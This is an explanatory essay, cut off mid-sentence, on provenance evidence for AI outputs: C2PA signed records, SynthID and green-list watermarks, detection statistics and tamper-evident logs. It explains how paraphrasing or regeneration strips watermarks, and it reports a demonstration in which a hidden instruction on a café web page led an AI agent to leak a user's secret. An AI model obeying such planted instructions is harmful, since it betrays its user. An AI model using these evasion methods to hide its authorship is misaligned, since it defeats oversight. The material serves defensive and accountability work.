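# Attached Provenance Records and Intrinsic Signals as Evidence for AI Accountability

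## Labels attached to a thing and traces inside it

The provenance of a thing is who or what made it and what has happened to it since. It matters to AI governance because holding a company or a person accountable for an AI output, a model or a chip requires some way of telling where it came from. Evidence of provenance can be information attached to the thing, like a signed credential on an image file, or it can be part of the thing itself, like a faint pattern that an AI company hides in an image's pixels.

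Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded railway station. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the image comes with a signed record attached and an invisible watermark in the pixels. The record, called a manifest, follows the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and apps show it to users as Content Credentials. The watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. The user posts a screenshot of the image, and a week later a stranger sees it with a caption about a real flood.

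The stranger learns nothing from the manifest, because a screenshot is a new file made only from what is on the display, and the manifest was never shown there. The *Frequently-asked questions* of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that supplies free software for the C2PA standard, confirm that no C2PA data passes from the original into a screenshot. With the original file, the stranger could have learned from the manifest which tool made the picture, when, and what edits followed.

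The watermark is more likely to survive, because the screenshot copied the pixels. If the stranger uploads the image to OpenAI's public checking page, the page will probably report a SynthID signal. This provides less information than an attached record could. OpenAI describes the signal as a sign that its tools processed the file, which doesn't reveal the edit history. OpenAI also says on its help page that a positive result doesn't confirm that the picture is accurate or that the caption fits it. Similarly, *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) treats both records and watermarks as evidence of how a file came into being, and calls for independent confirmation of the event in the picture.

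### The basic terms

An attached record is information about a thing's origin that is attached to the thing but can be separated from it. Most digital photographs carry an unsigned record of the date and the camera, which anyone can edit. If a record has a cryptographic signature, a reader can detect such edits. An intrinsic signal is evidence of origin in the thing itself. The maker may insert it deliberately, as with a watermark, or it may arise unintentionally, like the statistical regularities that some image generators leave in their pictures. An unintentional signal is called an innate trait. Stripping is the accidental or deliberate loss of an attached record while the thing it described stays usable.

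Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, express the distinction by writing a media file as *x* = (*p*, *r*, *c*), where *p* is the observable content, *r* the records attached to it or recoverable from elsewhere, and *c* the context available to the person checking. A screenshot keeps most of *p* but loses any part of *r* stored in the file. The two kinds of evidence also respond to changes in opposite ways. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that a digital signature should break when anyone alters the document, whereas an AI watermark should remain readable after considerable alteration.

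The same contrast applies to AI models and chips. For a model, a published model card is an attached record, and a statistical trait of the model's weights (its learned numbers) is an intrinsic signal. For a chip, a serial number is the record and a physical trait of the silicon is the signal.

A signature check either passes or fails, but detecting an intrinsic signal is a statistical judgement, and two rates measure its accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of items with the signal that the detector finds. The false positive rate is the share of items without the signal that it wrongly flags. The detector's operator sets the threshold, and loosening it raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little without the matching false positive rate. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, used 10,000 photographs and 30 common changes, including cropping, rotation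 and compression, to test the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marked images.

False positives do the most damage when synthetic items are rare. In an example from Jia and colleagues, 1% of items are synthetic and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 items, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 synthetic ones but also flags 99 of the 9,900 others, so only about 48% of its alarms are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 90% would be correct. The problem also arises in practice. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector reported AI involvement in five images that politicians had shared, although the people who posted them denied it. A denial proves little by itself, but Google updated the tool after the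 investigation.

### Whose cooperation, and what is left

People arguing about these schemes often confuse two questions: whose cooperation a scheme needs to work at all, and what a checker still has after someone strips the record. The table shows whose cooperation each scheme needs.

| Kind of evidence | The maker | Those who pass the thing on | The checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached record | Must create it | Must keep it with the thing | Must read it and have reason to trust its issuer |
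| Watermark | Must insert it | Need do nothing | Must have the matching detector |
| Innate trait | Need do nothing | Need do nothing | Must have something to compare it with |

Attached records are most vulnerable in the middle column, since the people and platforms in it often have no stake in the record. For the news site Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. The platforms labeled them inconsistently. Some of the unlabeled files may have kept their machine-readable marks without the platform acting on them, but an ordinary viewer would still have seen no label.

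A watermark still depends on the maker's cooperation. Susser and colleagues describe watermarking as a collaboration between the company that generates content and whoever tries to detect it. If the company declines to take part, there is no watermark to detect. For content without a watermark, *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of deepfake detectors, argues that the only recourse is passive detection, which means using only the file's own traits, and no mark from the maker, to judge whether AI produced it.

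Passive detection requires nothing from the maker, but it depends on having suitable material for comparison, which is harder to meet than it looks. A detector learns from examples and classifies new items by how closely they resemble those examples. Jia and colleagues report that one detector, SAFE, classified 88.4% of images correctly when the generators were new to it, but only 58.6% when the subject matter was new.

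Removing an attached record leaves nothing of it in the file, though a copy may exist elsewhere. A watermark leaves a short message. The SynthID version that Gowal and colleagues tested holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough for an identifier but far too little for an edit history. An innate trait supports only a probabilistic judgement. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), rates watermarks as resistant to removal by platforms and signed records as not resistant. It rates neither as resistant to a deliberate attack.

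Keeping the questions separate prevents the common mistake of treating durability as coverage. Even a watermark that survives every screenshot doesn't help with images from a generator that never inserted one.

### Three causes of loss

Evidence can disappear through careless handling, casual removal, or a skilled attack. Careless handling involves no intent to hide anything, as when a messaging app shrinks a photograph and discards its metadata, or a website converts the file to another format. Gowal and colleagues observe that people often strip metadata by accident.

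A casual remover wants to get rid of the label but will spend only a few minutes trying, with a screenshot or a free tool. That is enough to remove attached records and visible logos. An invisible watermark built to withstand cropping and compression has a fair chance of surviving, because the remover is mostly doing what careless users do without intending to remove the label.

A skilled adversary can attack a watermark by studying the detector, or by having a second generative model redraw the image so that it looks the same but loses the hidden pattern. Gowal and colleagues aim to make attacks too expensive at scale for outsiders who can only query the system, which they call more achievable than stopping a determined adversary who has the watermarking model itself. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as nation states, to defeat even the best current versions of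 signed records, watermarks and content fingerprints (short codes computed from content and compared with a registry of known items).

A survival figure should therefore be reported with the cause of the changes the signal survived. The 99.98% for SynthID covers changes caused by careless handling and supports no conclusion about changes made by an adversary. Jia and colleagues account for this by defining a signal's durability as the probability that a checker can still read it after the changes typical of a given route, provided it was readable at the start. A signal with a durability of 0.9 on the route from a phone to a family chat may have a durability close to zero on a route that runs through a professional forger.

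### What a missing label means

The durability of labels also affects what a viewer can conclude from finding none. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made, their makers label 80% of them with a record or a watermark when they are created, and 10% of those labels survive. Then 240 AI-made images start with a label and 24 still have it. The other 276 are unlabelled, as are the 700 human-made images, so an unlabelled image has a 276 in 976 chance of being AI-made, or about 28%. Finding no label therefore lowers the viewer's estimate by less than two percentage points from the initial 30%.

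If 95% of the labels survive, 228 of the 300 AI-made images keep a label and 72 have none. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made then drops to 72 in 772, or about 9%.

In general, if π is the share of images that are AI-made, *c* the coverage (the share of those that get a label at birth) and *s* the survival rate, and if no human-made image carries a label by mistake, then

P(AI-made | no label) = π(1 − *cs*) / (1 − π*cs*).

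A missing label is informative only when coverage and survival are both high, because the result depends on the product of the two. With 95% survival but only 20% coverage, the unlabelled image is still 26% likely to be AI-made. With 80% coverage and 100% survival, the likelihood falls to about 8%. Getting it below 1% would take a product of nearly 98%.

Marking of AI-generated content is becoming more common. Apple's iOS 27.2 adds SynthID to images from its Image Playground app and to some AI-edited photographs, as Chawake reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Detectors have limits, however. Google's public SynthID detector covers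 four companies, and Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that a clean scan cannot prove a file is human-made. OpenAI draws no conclusion when its checker finds nothing. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares an image without credentials to a cereal box with no nutrition label, which leaves the shopper not knowing what is inside.

The calculation also overstates the labels' usefulness in one respect, because it treats every AI-made image as equally likely to lose its label. Someone who posts a picture to deceive has a reason to remove its label, unlike someone who posts a cartoon of their dog. The average survival rate could be 95% even if almost no labels survive on the images that a fact-checker most wants to catch. If *s* is zero for some class of images, the formula returns π, so a missing label gives the checker no evidence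 about whether an image in that class is AI-made.

When some images carry AI labels, viewers seem more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered belief that the depicted events had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in the unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents in two experiments, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of such an effect, so it is probably real but small.

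In the German experiment, some extra trust in unlabelled posts was justified. Once three of the six AI images carried labels, three of the nine remaining posts were AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled post was AI-made fell from 50% to 33%. It would be a mistake to extend the same trust to a feed where few AI images keep their labels.

Inferring that content is fake because it lacks a provenance record needs just as much caution. Susser and colleagues note that checkers could deter people from removing records by treating a missing record as suspicious, but only if all content, real or synthetic, had a record to begin with. Young and colleagues think viewers may grow more sceptical of content without provenance as records become common, and they worry about citizens who film human rights abuses without provenance tools. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on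 evidence before the International Criminal Court, shows the harm that scepticism could do. Footage of atrocities often reaches investigators after messaging apps have removed its metadata and a chain of accounts has reposted it. Those gaps may be innocent, but they can become grounds for alleging manipulation, and a court that insisted on perfect provenance would risk excluding much genuine evidence from war zones.

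## The case for signed records

Supporters of signed records mostly accept that viewers can learn little from a missing label. Their argument is about the files that have a record, and many now emphasize certifying genuine photographs over catching fakes. Engadget's *Instagram chief* reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects AI content to overtake other imagery and thinks "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media".

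Signing genuine images is more practical than labelling fakes because the people involved have a reason to cooperate. A news agency wants readers to recognise its photographs and will go to some trouble to make that possible, whereas someone who makes a fake to deceive wants it unlabelled and can choose a generator that adds no label. Camera makers see a market in this. Reuters tested signing on two Canon models and found that they reliably produced authenticated provenance data, according to Canon (2026), which sells the system to newsrooms. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, from a Stanford project, describes the change as a move from "reactive deepfake detection to affirmative proof of origin". The idea is older than the current wave of AI images. Young and colleagues recount that Microsoft's early prototype was meant to show that news from a trusted source had reached the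 reader unaltered, and that labelling AI content came later.

Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain why Google made the same choice for its phones. They want to sort images by whether they have verifiable proof of how they were made, rather than into "AI" and "not AI". The Pixel 10 therefore attaches a record to every JPEG its camera app takes. Their stated reason is that labelling AI images makes people trust unlabelled ones more, but that effect is probably small, and the motives of the people involved are the stronger argument.

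### What a manifest contains

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera first writes statements, called assertions, about the picture: the camera model, the time, perhaps the location, and a small preview image. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) lists two assertions that every manifest must have. One lists the actions performed on the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file.

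The hard binding uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, one of the functions the standard allows, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. The camera leaves the manifest's bytes out of the calculation because the manifest sits inside the file.

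The camera then hashes each assertion and lists the results in a block called the claim, which it signs with a private key. If *F* is the image data, *H* the hash function and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ the assertions, with *H*(*F*) stored in *a*₁, then

claim = (*H*(*a*₁), …, *H*(*a*ₙ)), and signature = Sign(private key, claim).

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make it. A forger who alters the picture changes *H*(*F*), which then no longer matches *a*₁. Updating *a*₁ changes *H*(*a*₁), which then no longer matches the claim. Updating the claim invalidates the signature, which the forger can't repair without the private key.

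A signature by itself doesn't identify anyone, because a forger can create a new pair of keys and call it "Reuters". A certificate links a public key to a named signer and is signed by a certificate authority that has checked the link. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check a site's identity. Whoever checks the certificate also needs a reason to trust the authority, so C2PA maintains a trust list of approved authorities. C2PA's specification defines three grades of manifest. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid one also has an intact signature from a certificate that was in date and that its issuer had not withdrawn. A trusted one is valid and its signer's certificate leads back to an accepted authority. A forger who made their own "Reuters" certificate could produce a valid manifest but not a trusted one.

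The signer is usually a camera or software, so its signature doesn't identify who published the picture. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* that C2PA has tightened its rules so that only tools sign manifests. Publishers add their identity through a second signature with a separate certificate. IPTC keeps a list of organisations it has verified as news publishers, but it doesn't judge the quality or truth of what they publish.

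### How the record follows an edit

When the photographer crops the picture in an editing program, the bytes change and the first hard binding no longer matches. The program writes a new manifest with a new hash, lists the crop as an action, and includes the camera's manifest as an "ingredient". An ingredient can be a parent (the file the editor started from), a component (such as a clip in a longer video), or an input (such as the prompt given to an image generator). The new manifest contains a hash of the old one, so any later change to the camera's statements would break the link. C2PA's guidance for developers recommends a new manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because each one takes work to sign and check.

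A reader can verify only part of such a chain. The reader has the cropped picture but not the original, so they can't recompute the original's hash. The specification requires the editing program to validate the earlier manifest when it imports the file and to record the result. The reader can confirm that the camera's manifest is unchanged, but must trust the editing program's record that the manifest belonged to this picture and that the crop was the only edit. C2PA also acknowledges that provenance can have gaps, because someone may change a file with a tool that doesn't update the record.

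News organisations sometimes want to remove part of a picture's history because a location or an exact time can endanger a source. The standard lets an editor delete such details from an earlier manifest if the new claim notes the deletion, but the editor may not delete the list of actions or the hard binding. IPTC reports that few tools handle this well yet. In the meantime, it recommends that the publisher remove every earlier manifest and sign a new one containing only what it is willing to vouch for. IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, as saying "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." Removing every earlier manifest protects sources, but the public can then no longer trace the picture back to a camera and has to rely on the publisher's signed word.

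### What a validator can establish

Software that checks a manifest, called a validator, repeats the calculations and compares the results.

| Check | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|
| Hash of the file against the hard binding | The file changed after signing |
| Hash of each assertion against the claim | Someone altered or removed a statement |
| Signature on the claim | The claim changed, or another key signed it |
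| Certificate against the trust list | No accepted authority vouches for the signer |
| Time-stamp and withdrawal status | The certificate had expired, or its issuer had withdrawn it |
| Earlier manifests against their hashes | Someone altered or removed part of the history |

The checks on a signed record don't need a threshold, unlike a watermark detector. The chance that an altered file matches a given 256-bit hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, which is effectively zero. Mistakes can still come from a stolen key, faulty software, a careless certificate authority or a weakness in the signature method, but not from measurement error.

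This precision covers only whether the holder of a certain key signed certain statements about certain bytes. IPTC points out that a validator can detect a change but can't determine whether it was malicious, so a news site that shrinks a signed photograph without re-signing it causes the same failure as a propagandist who paints out a person. Passing the check doesn't show that the statements are true. Young and colleagues say that confidence in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer, and C2PA describes its standard as "not a cure-all for misinformation".

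A signed record also has more room than a watermark, which can hold little more than an identifier. A manifest can include the publisher's name, a caption, usage rights, the list of edits and the tools that made them. It can also include good evidence of when a picture existed. A time-stamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. Starling Lab (2024) compares this to printing the serial number of a truck's seal in a newspaper's classified advertisements, which shows that the truck was sealed before the paper went to press. The time-stamp proves that the picture existed by a certain time, but not how much earlier someone made it. Without a time-stamp, a manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires, which would be a problem for an archive. Because photographers often work without a connection, Lynch and Hanna's team built a clock into the Pixel 10 that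 the user can't reset and that lets the phone issue its own signed time-stamps offline.

### The answer to stripping

One objection is that anyone can remove the record. IPTC replies that the metadata is "removable by design". Many tools and platforms remove metadata for legitimate reasons, and forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and take control away from users. IPTC recommends watermarks and content fingerprints to recover lost manifests, and it hopes that the absence of a record will eventually be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy.

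Removal is less of a problem for records that authenticate genuine material than for AI labels. Someone who makes a fake benefits from removing its label. If a genuine photograph loses its record, its origin becomes unknown, which hurts the photographer but doesn't help a fake pass as real. A forger who wants the benefit of a record has to produce a false one, which is harder than deleting a true one.

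IPTC's hope about missing records is much harder to fulfil. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 300 of them AI-made, suppose that cameras sign 10% of the 700 genuine ones and half of those records survive. If no AI-made image has a camera's record, a viewer can rely on the 35 photographs that still have one. The remaining 965 images have a 31% chance of being AI-made, compared with 30% before anyone looked for a record. If cameras signed 95% of the genuine images and 95% of the records survived, only about 68 genuine images would lack one, and an image without a record would have about an 81% chance of being AI-made. A surviving record is therefore useful as soon as signing begins, but a missing one becomes informative only when nearly everyone signs. Until then, suspicion of unsigned images would fall mostly on genuine ones. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*,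 an independent review, adds that although C2PA intends signing to be a free choice, a missing record can count against a file, and not every creator wants to be identified.

### Signed models and datasets

The method also works for files other than pictures, and IPTC notes that the C2PA standard covers AI model files. A developer can hash a file of model weights and sign the hash, and anyone who downloads the file can hash it again and compare the results. If someone has replaced the file in transit, for example with a version that has a hidden harmful behaviour, the hashes differ. The specification also allows one manifest to cover a collection of files, such as the folders of an AI training set. A validator then reports any listed file that is missing or altered.

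The signature establishes that the file is the one the developer released, which is useful to a hospital or bank that wants to run only an approved model. It provides no evidence about how the model behaves. Similarly, signing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, proves who issued the description but not that it is accurate. Training the model further produces a new file with a new hash. The developer who does this can list the original as a parent ingredient, as an editing program does for a photograph, but a dishonest developer can leave it out and sign the result as original work.

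### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Accountability often requires a history of events, such as every occasion on which a company's staff read users' conversations. An ordinary log is weak evidence because the company that keeps it can edit it. An append-only log makes such edits detectable by linking the entries with hashes. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, the log stores

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

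so that each hash depends on every entry before it. Suppose an auditor writes down *h*₁₀₀ in March, and the company alters entry 40 in April. Every hash from the 40th onwards changes, and the new *h*₁₀₀ doesn't match the auditor's note. The note is essential. If nobody outside the company had kept a hash, the company could recompute the whole chain after the change and present a log with no visible fault. Large logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a line, which lets a reader confirm one entry among a million with about 20 hashes.

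*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two more ways a log's operator can deceive readers. In a rollback, the operator presents an old version of the log that predates an embarrassing entry. In a split view, the operator shows different readers different logs, each internally consistent. Readers can catch both by comparing hashes with other readers or relying on independent witnesses.

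Even a perfect hash chain proves only that nobody rewrote the entries, not that the operator recorded every event. If a company reads users' conversations twelve times and logs only ten of those occasions, every hash in the log will still be correct.

Shiina and colleagues propose to close the gap by requiring a log entry before the event can happen. Their system, CORDE, is for AI services that process private prompts inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the company running the service can't look inside. Some data must still leave, for instance when an AI agent searches the web or the provider investigates a fault. The software first sends the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log that the user can inspect, and it releases the data only after the log confirms the entry.

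An attestation gives a user reason to believe that the service follows this rule. It is a statement about the software a machine is running, signed with a secret key built into the machine's chip. The user compares it with the expected software, which the user or an auditor has reviewed. The service also has to commit to one log, identified by its public key, and the user checks the retrieved entries against the same key, which prevents a split view. To expose missing entries, the log numbers each user's entries in sequence and signs the latest number together with a random value that the user has just supplied. A user who receives a signed 57 but finds only 56 entries knows that one is missing, and the random value rules out an old reply.

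The researchers ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses simulated online services, with and without CORDE. The average task took 154.34 seconds with it and 153.66 without, an increase of 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log, and when the researchers deliberately made log entries fail, the corresponding requests didn't go out. In a separate demonstration, a café's web page contained a hidden instruction that tricked the agent into sending out a user's secret. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the log contained the request with the secret, so the user could discover the leak even though CORDE hadn't prevented it.

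The results show that logging before release adds little delay, at least for agents that spend nearly all their time on model inference. The guarantee still depends on the chip maker, correct software and a careful review of that software. A provider could also encrypt logged data so that only it can read it. Shiina and colleagues assume that it won't, because the strange entry would remain in the log for others to question. The larger restriction is that every event must pass through software that refuses to act without a log entry. A company's log of its training runs would be complete in the same sense only if every computer on which it could train a model enforced this rule.

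### What the case depends on

Lynch and Hanna say that signed records can reach their full potential only if they are widely adopted. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft now attach C2PA records to AI-made content. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that can sign images, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to the coalition. Audiences have noticed less of this adoption, because most software doesn't display the records by default. IPTC says that a reader generally needs a browser extension or one of the few sites that show them. A publisher pays a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year for an identity certificate, and fitting the signing into the newsroom's systems costs more.

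The keys must also stay secret, because anyone who extracts a camera's private key can sign any picture as if the camera had taken it. On the Pixel 10, a security chip generates and stores the keys, and Google issues a certificate only after an attestation shows that a genuine phone is running the genuine camera app. Each key signs a single photograph. Google does this for privacy, because two photographs signed with the same key would reveal a common source, but it also limits the damage from a leaked key. Many cameras have weaker protection. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results and that manufacturers need to build secure hardware into their devices. Researchers at ETH Zurich want to sign the data inside the image sensor itself (PetaPixel, *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos*, 2026). C2PA certificates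 now include a security level, so a validator can distinguish a well-protected signer from a weak one, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the standard isn't yet fit for journalism or legal evidence.

Finally, everyone who handles the file has to keep the record, beginning with the publisher. IPTC warns that newsrooms may need to reconfigure their publishing systems, which often discard metadata, and that they must sign every resized copy of an image separately. Newsrooms can't control what others do with the file after publication. LinkedIn, one of the more supportive platforms, displays a Content Credentials pin on signed images but strips the record from the copy it shows, so readers who see the pin are relying on LinkedIn's check of the signature and can't repeat it.

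## The case for signals inside the content

The main advantage of a signal inside the content is that it doesn't depend on the people and platforms that pass the content on. A watermark built to survive everyday changes is usually still readable after a screenshot, a conversion from PNG to JPEG or an upload to a platform that discards metadata. Some ordinary copies do lose it. The European Broadcasting Union saw Google's SynthID detector miss the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image.

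The argument is strongest for text, which usually has nowhere to keep a record. Young and colleagues note that C2PA metadata works for text only in formats with room for it, such as PDF files and Office documents. Pasting a chatbot's paragraph into an email copies only the characters, but it keeps any pattern in the word choice. The watermark that the AI company Anthropic puts in its Claude models' text may also persist through some editing, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

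An invisible signal is also easier to apply to everything than a visible label, which spoils the picture for the user. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google now lets users remove the visible marks from its AI images. The invisible SynthID watermark stays, because it doesn't spoil the picture. A company can therefore mark all its output by default, including output for users who would never have chosen a label.

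### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in these picks. With a secret key, the procedure at each step is:

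1. The software hashes the key together with the previous token, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The random number generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which makes green tokens more likely, and then picks a token as usual.

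A reader can't see the lists, but anyone with the key can recreate them from the text, without access to the model, and count the green tokens.

If the green tokens together had probability *q* before step 3, their probability afterwards is

*q*′ = *qe*^δ / (*qe*^δ + 1 − *q*).

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. If each has a probability of 50%, "overcast" is green, "grey" is red, and δ is 2, the chance of "overcast" rises to 88%. The lists would be different after a different word, and "grey" might be favoured instead.

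Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a stricter rule that bans red tokens completely. The ban makes detection very easy, since a person who doesn't know the lists has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row when half the vocabulary is green. But it also damages the writing, because the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is on the red list. Under the softer rule the model still writes "Obama", because a nearly certain word remains much more likely than the green alternatives even after they are boosted.

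### What the detector counts

Someone who writes without the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so in a text of *n* tokens the expected number is γ*n*. If *G* is the number the detector finds, the test statistic is

z = (*G* − γ*n*) / √(*n*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so z measures the excess in standard deviations.

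With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text without the watermark would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, about 7.07. A count of 128 gives z = 28 / 7.07, about 4.0. The p-value, the probability that an unwatermarked text has a count at least this high, is about 0.00004, or roughly 1 in 27,000. Watermarked text can score much higher. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages from news-like prompts with δ = 2, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and a threshold of z = 4 detected 98.4% of them.

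Suppose someone rewrites the 128-green passage and the count falls to 112. Then z = 12 / 7.07, about 1.7, and the p-value is about 0.045. If a university treated a score that high as proof, it would wrongly accuse about 45 of every 1,000 students who wrote their own essays.

Replacing roughly a third of the words at random is enough to do this. Each list depends on the previous token, so replacing a word disturbs two counts, its own and the next word's. The excess falls from 28 to 12 when about 43% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens remain intact. A pair remains intact only if both of its words are kept, which is true of 43% of pairs when about 65% of words are kept.

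A longer text can make up for the damage, because z grows with the square root of *n* if the share of green tokens stays the same. The rewritten passage is 56% green, and at that rate a text of about 1,100 tokens would reach z = 4 again. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) similarly found that after heavy rewriting by human paraphrasers, detection took about 800 tokens on average at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Detection is harder when someone uses software to remove the watermark deliberately.

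The false positive rate for a threshold on z can be derived mathematically, which is a large advantage in a dispute. Susser and colleagues explain that such guarantees are often possible for watermarks because the detector looks for a deliberately inserted pattern rather than habits that people might share. The derivation assumes that each token is an independent draw. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name forty times contains forty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

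### Why short texts and code carry little signal

A 30-token social media post with the same 64% share of green tokens as the 128-green passage has a z-score of only about 1.5. Short texts can score higher if the watermark is strong and the model is free to vary its wording, but neither an author nor a checker can count on that. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, 28 of 36 tokens were green, compared with the 9 expected by chance.

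Predictable text is a harder problem, because nearly certain tokens give the detector almost no evidence of a watermark. Suppose the next token is 99% certain and is red. With δ = 2, the boost raises the combined chance of all the green tokens from 1% to only about 7%, so the model nearly always writes the red token anyway. If the nearly certain token is green, the model would have written it without the watermark.

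Much computer code is predictable. After a programmer has typed the start of a loop over a list, the next dozen tokens are more or less fixed. Suppose a 200-token program has 160 forced tokens and 40 free choices that come out green 88% of the time. The expected green count is 80 + 35 = 115, which gives a z-score of about 2.1, too weak to support an accusation. Comments and variable names leave more freedom, so a heavily commented program carries more of the watermark than a terse one.

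Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed some of their 500 passages, typically ones in which the model reproduced memorised human writing. When they set aside the most predictable quarter of the passages, the detector caught all of the remaining 375.

Facts constrain wording too. In Anthropic's example, the only right word after Newton's *Principia* is "Mathematica". Anthropic also says that if Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, the watermark can only be in the few words Claude changed, perhaps too few to detect. Missing the watermark is appropriate in this case, since the essay is still mostly the person's work. A translation by Claude does carry the watermark because Claude chose every word, although the ideas may be entirely someone else's.

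### SynthID in text

SynthID is a family of watermarks, and the text version works quite differently from the image version. Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the text version in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Like the green-list scheme, it derives a random seed from a key and the preceding words and scores the finished text against the same key, but it picks each token differently.

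Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, gives a compact account of the method, called tournament sampling. For each of *m* secret keys, the software computes a value of 0 or 1 for a candidate token:

*g*ᵢ(token, context) = hash(keyᵢ, context, token) mod 2,

where the context is the last few tokens. The software draws 2^*m* candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In the first round the candidate with *g*₁ = 1 beats one with *g*₁ = 0, and ties go to a random winner. The second round uses *g*₂, and so on until one token remains. The detector averages the *g* values over the text. Without a watermark the average is about one half, and with one it is higher.

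A single round between "overcast" and "grey", each with a 50% chance of being drawn, shows why this barely affects quality. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its chance is 75%. If the values are reversed, its chance is 25%, and if they are equal, it stays at 50%. Averaged over all keys, its chance is exactly 50%, as before. The green-list method lacks this balance because its boost can make an unlikely green word more common than it would be under the model's original probabilities.

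By the same calculation, the signal weakens as the next token becomes more predictable. The winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time when the two draws produce different tokens, and half the time when they produce the same one. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% probability, the winner has a 1 in 62.5% of cases on average. If one token has a 99% probability, this falls to 50.5%, which is hardly distinguishable from no watermark.

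The software also skips the watermark whenever a context recurs in the same response, so the same bias doesn't act twice on the same phrase. The main evidence on quality comes from nearly 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini, where users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't differ significantly between marked and unmarked text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*).

### Watermarks in images

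A developer can add a watermark to an image after it is finished, because millions of pixel values can shift slightly without anyone noticing. Text doesn't allow such invisible changes, because a reader sees every word, and swapping in synonyms afterwards can change the meaning. SynthID therefore marks text during generation and images afterwards.

Gowal and colleagues describe the image watermark as a pair of neural networks. An encoder *E* takes an image *x* and returns a nearly identical one with the watermark. A decoder *D* takes any image and returns a score for whether the watermark is present. Nobody designs the pattern by hand. The developers train the two networks together on many images, and between them they put a random everyday change τ, such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression. Training searches for the *E* and *D* that minimise the average of

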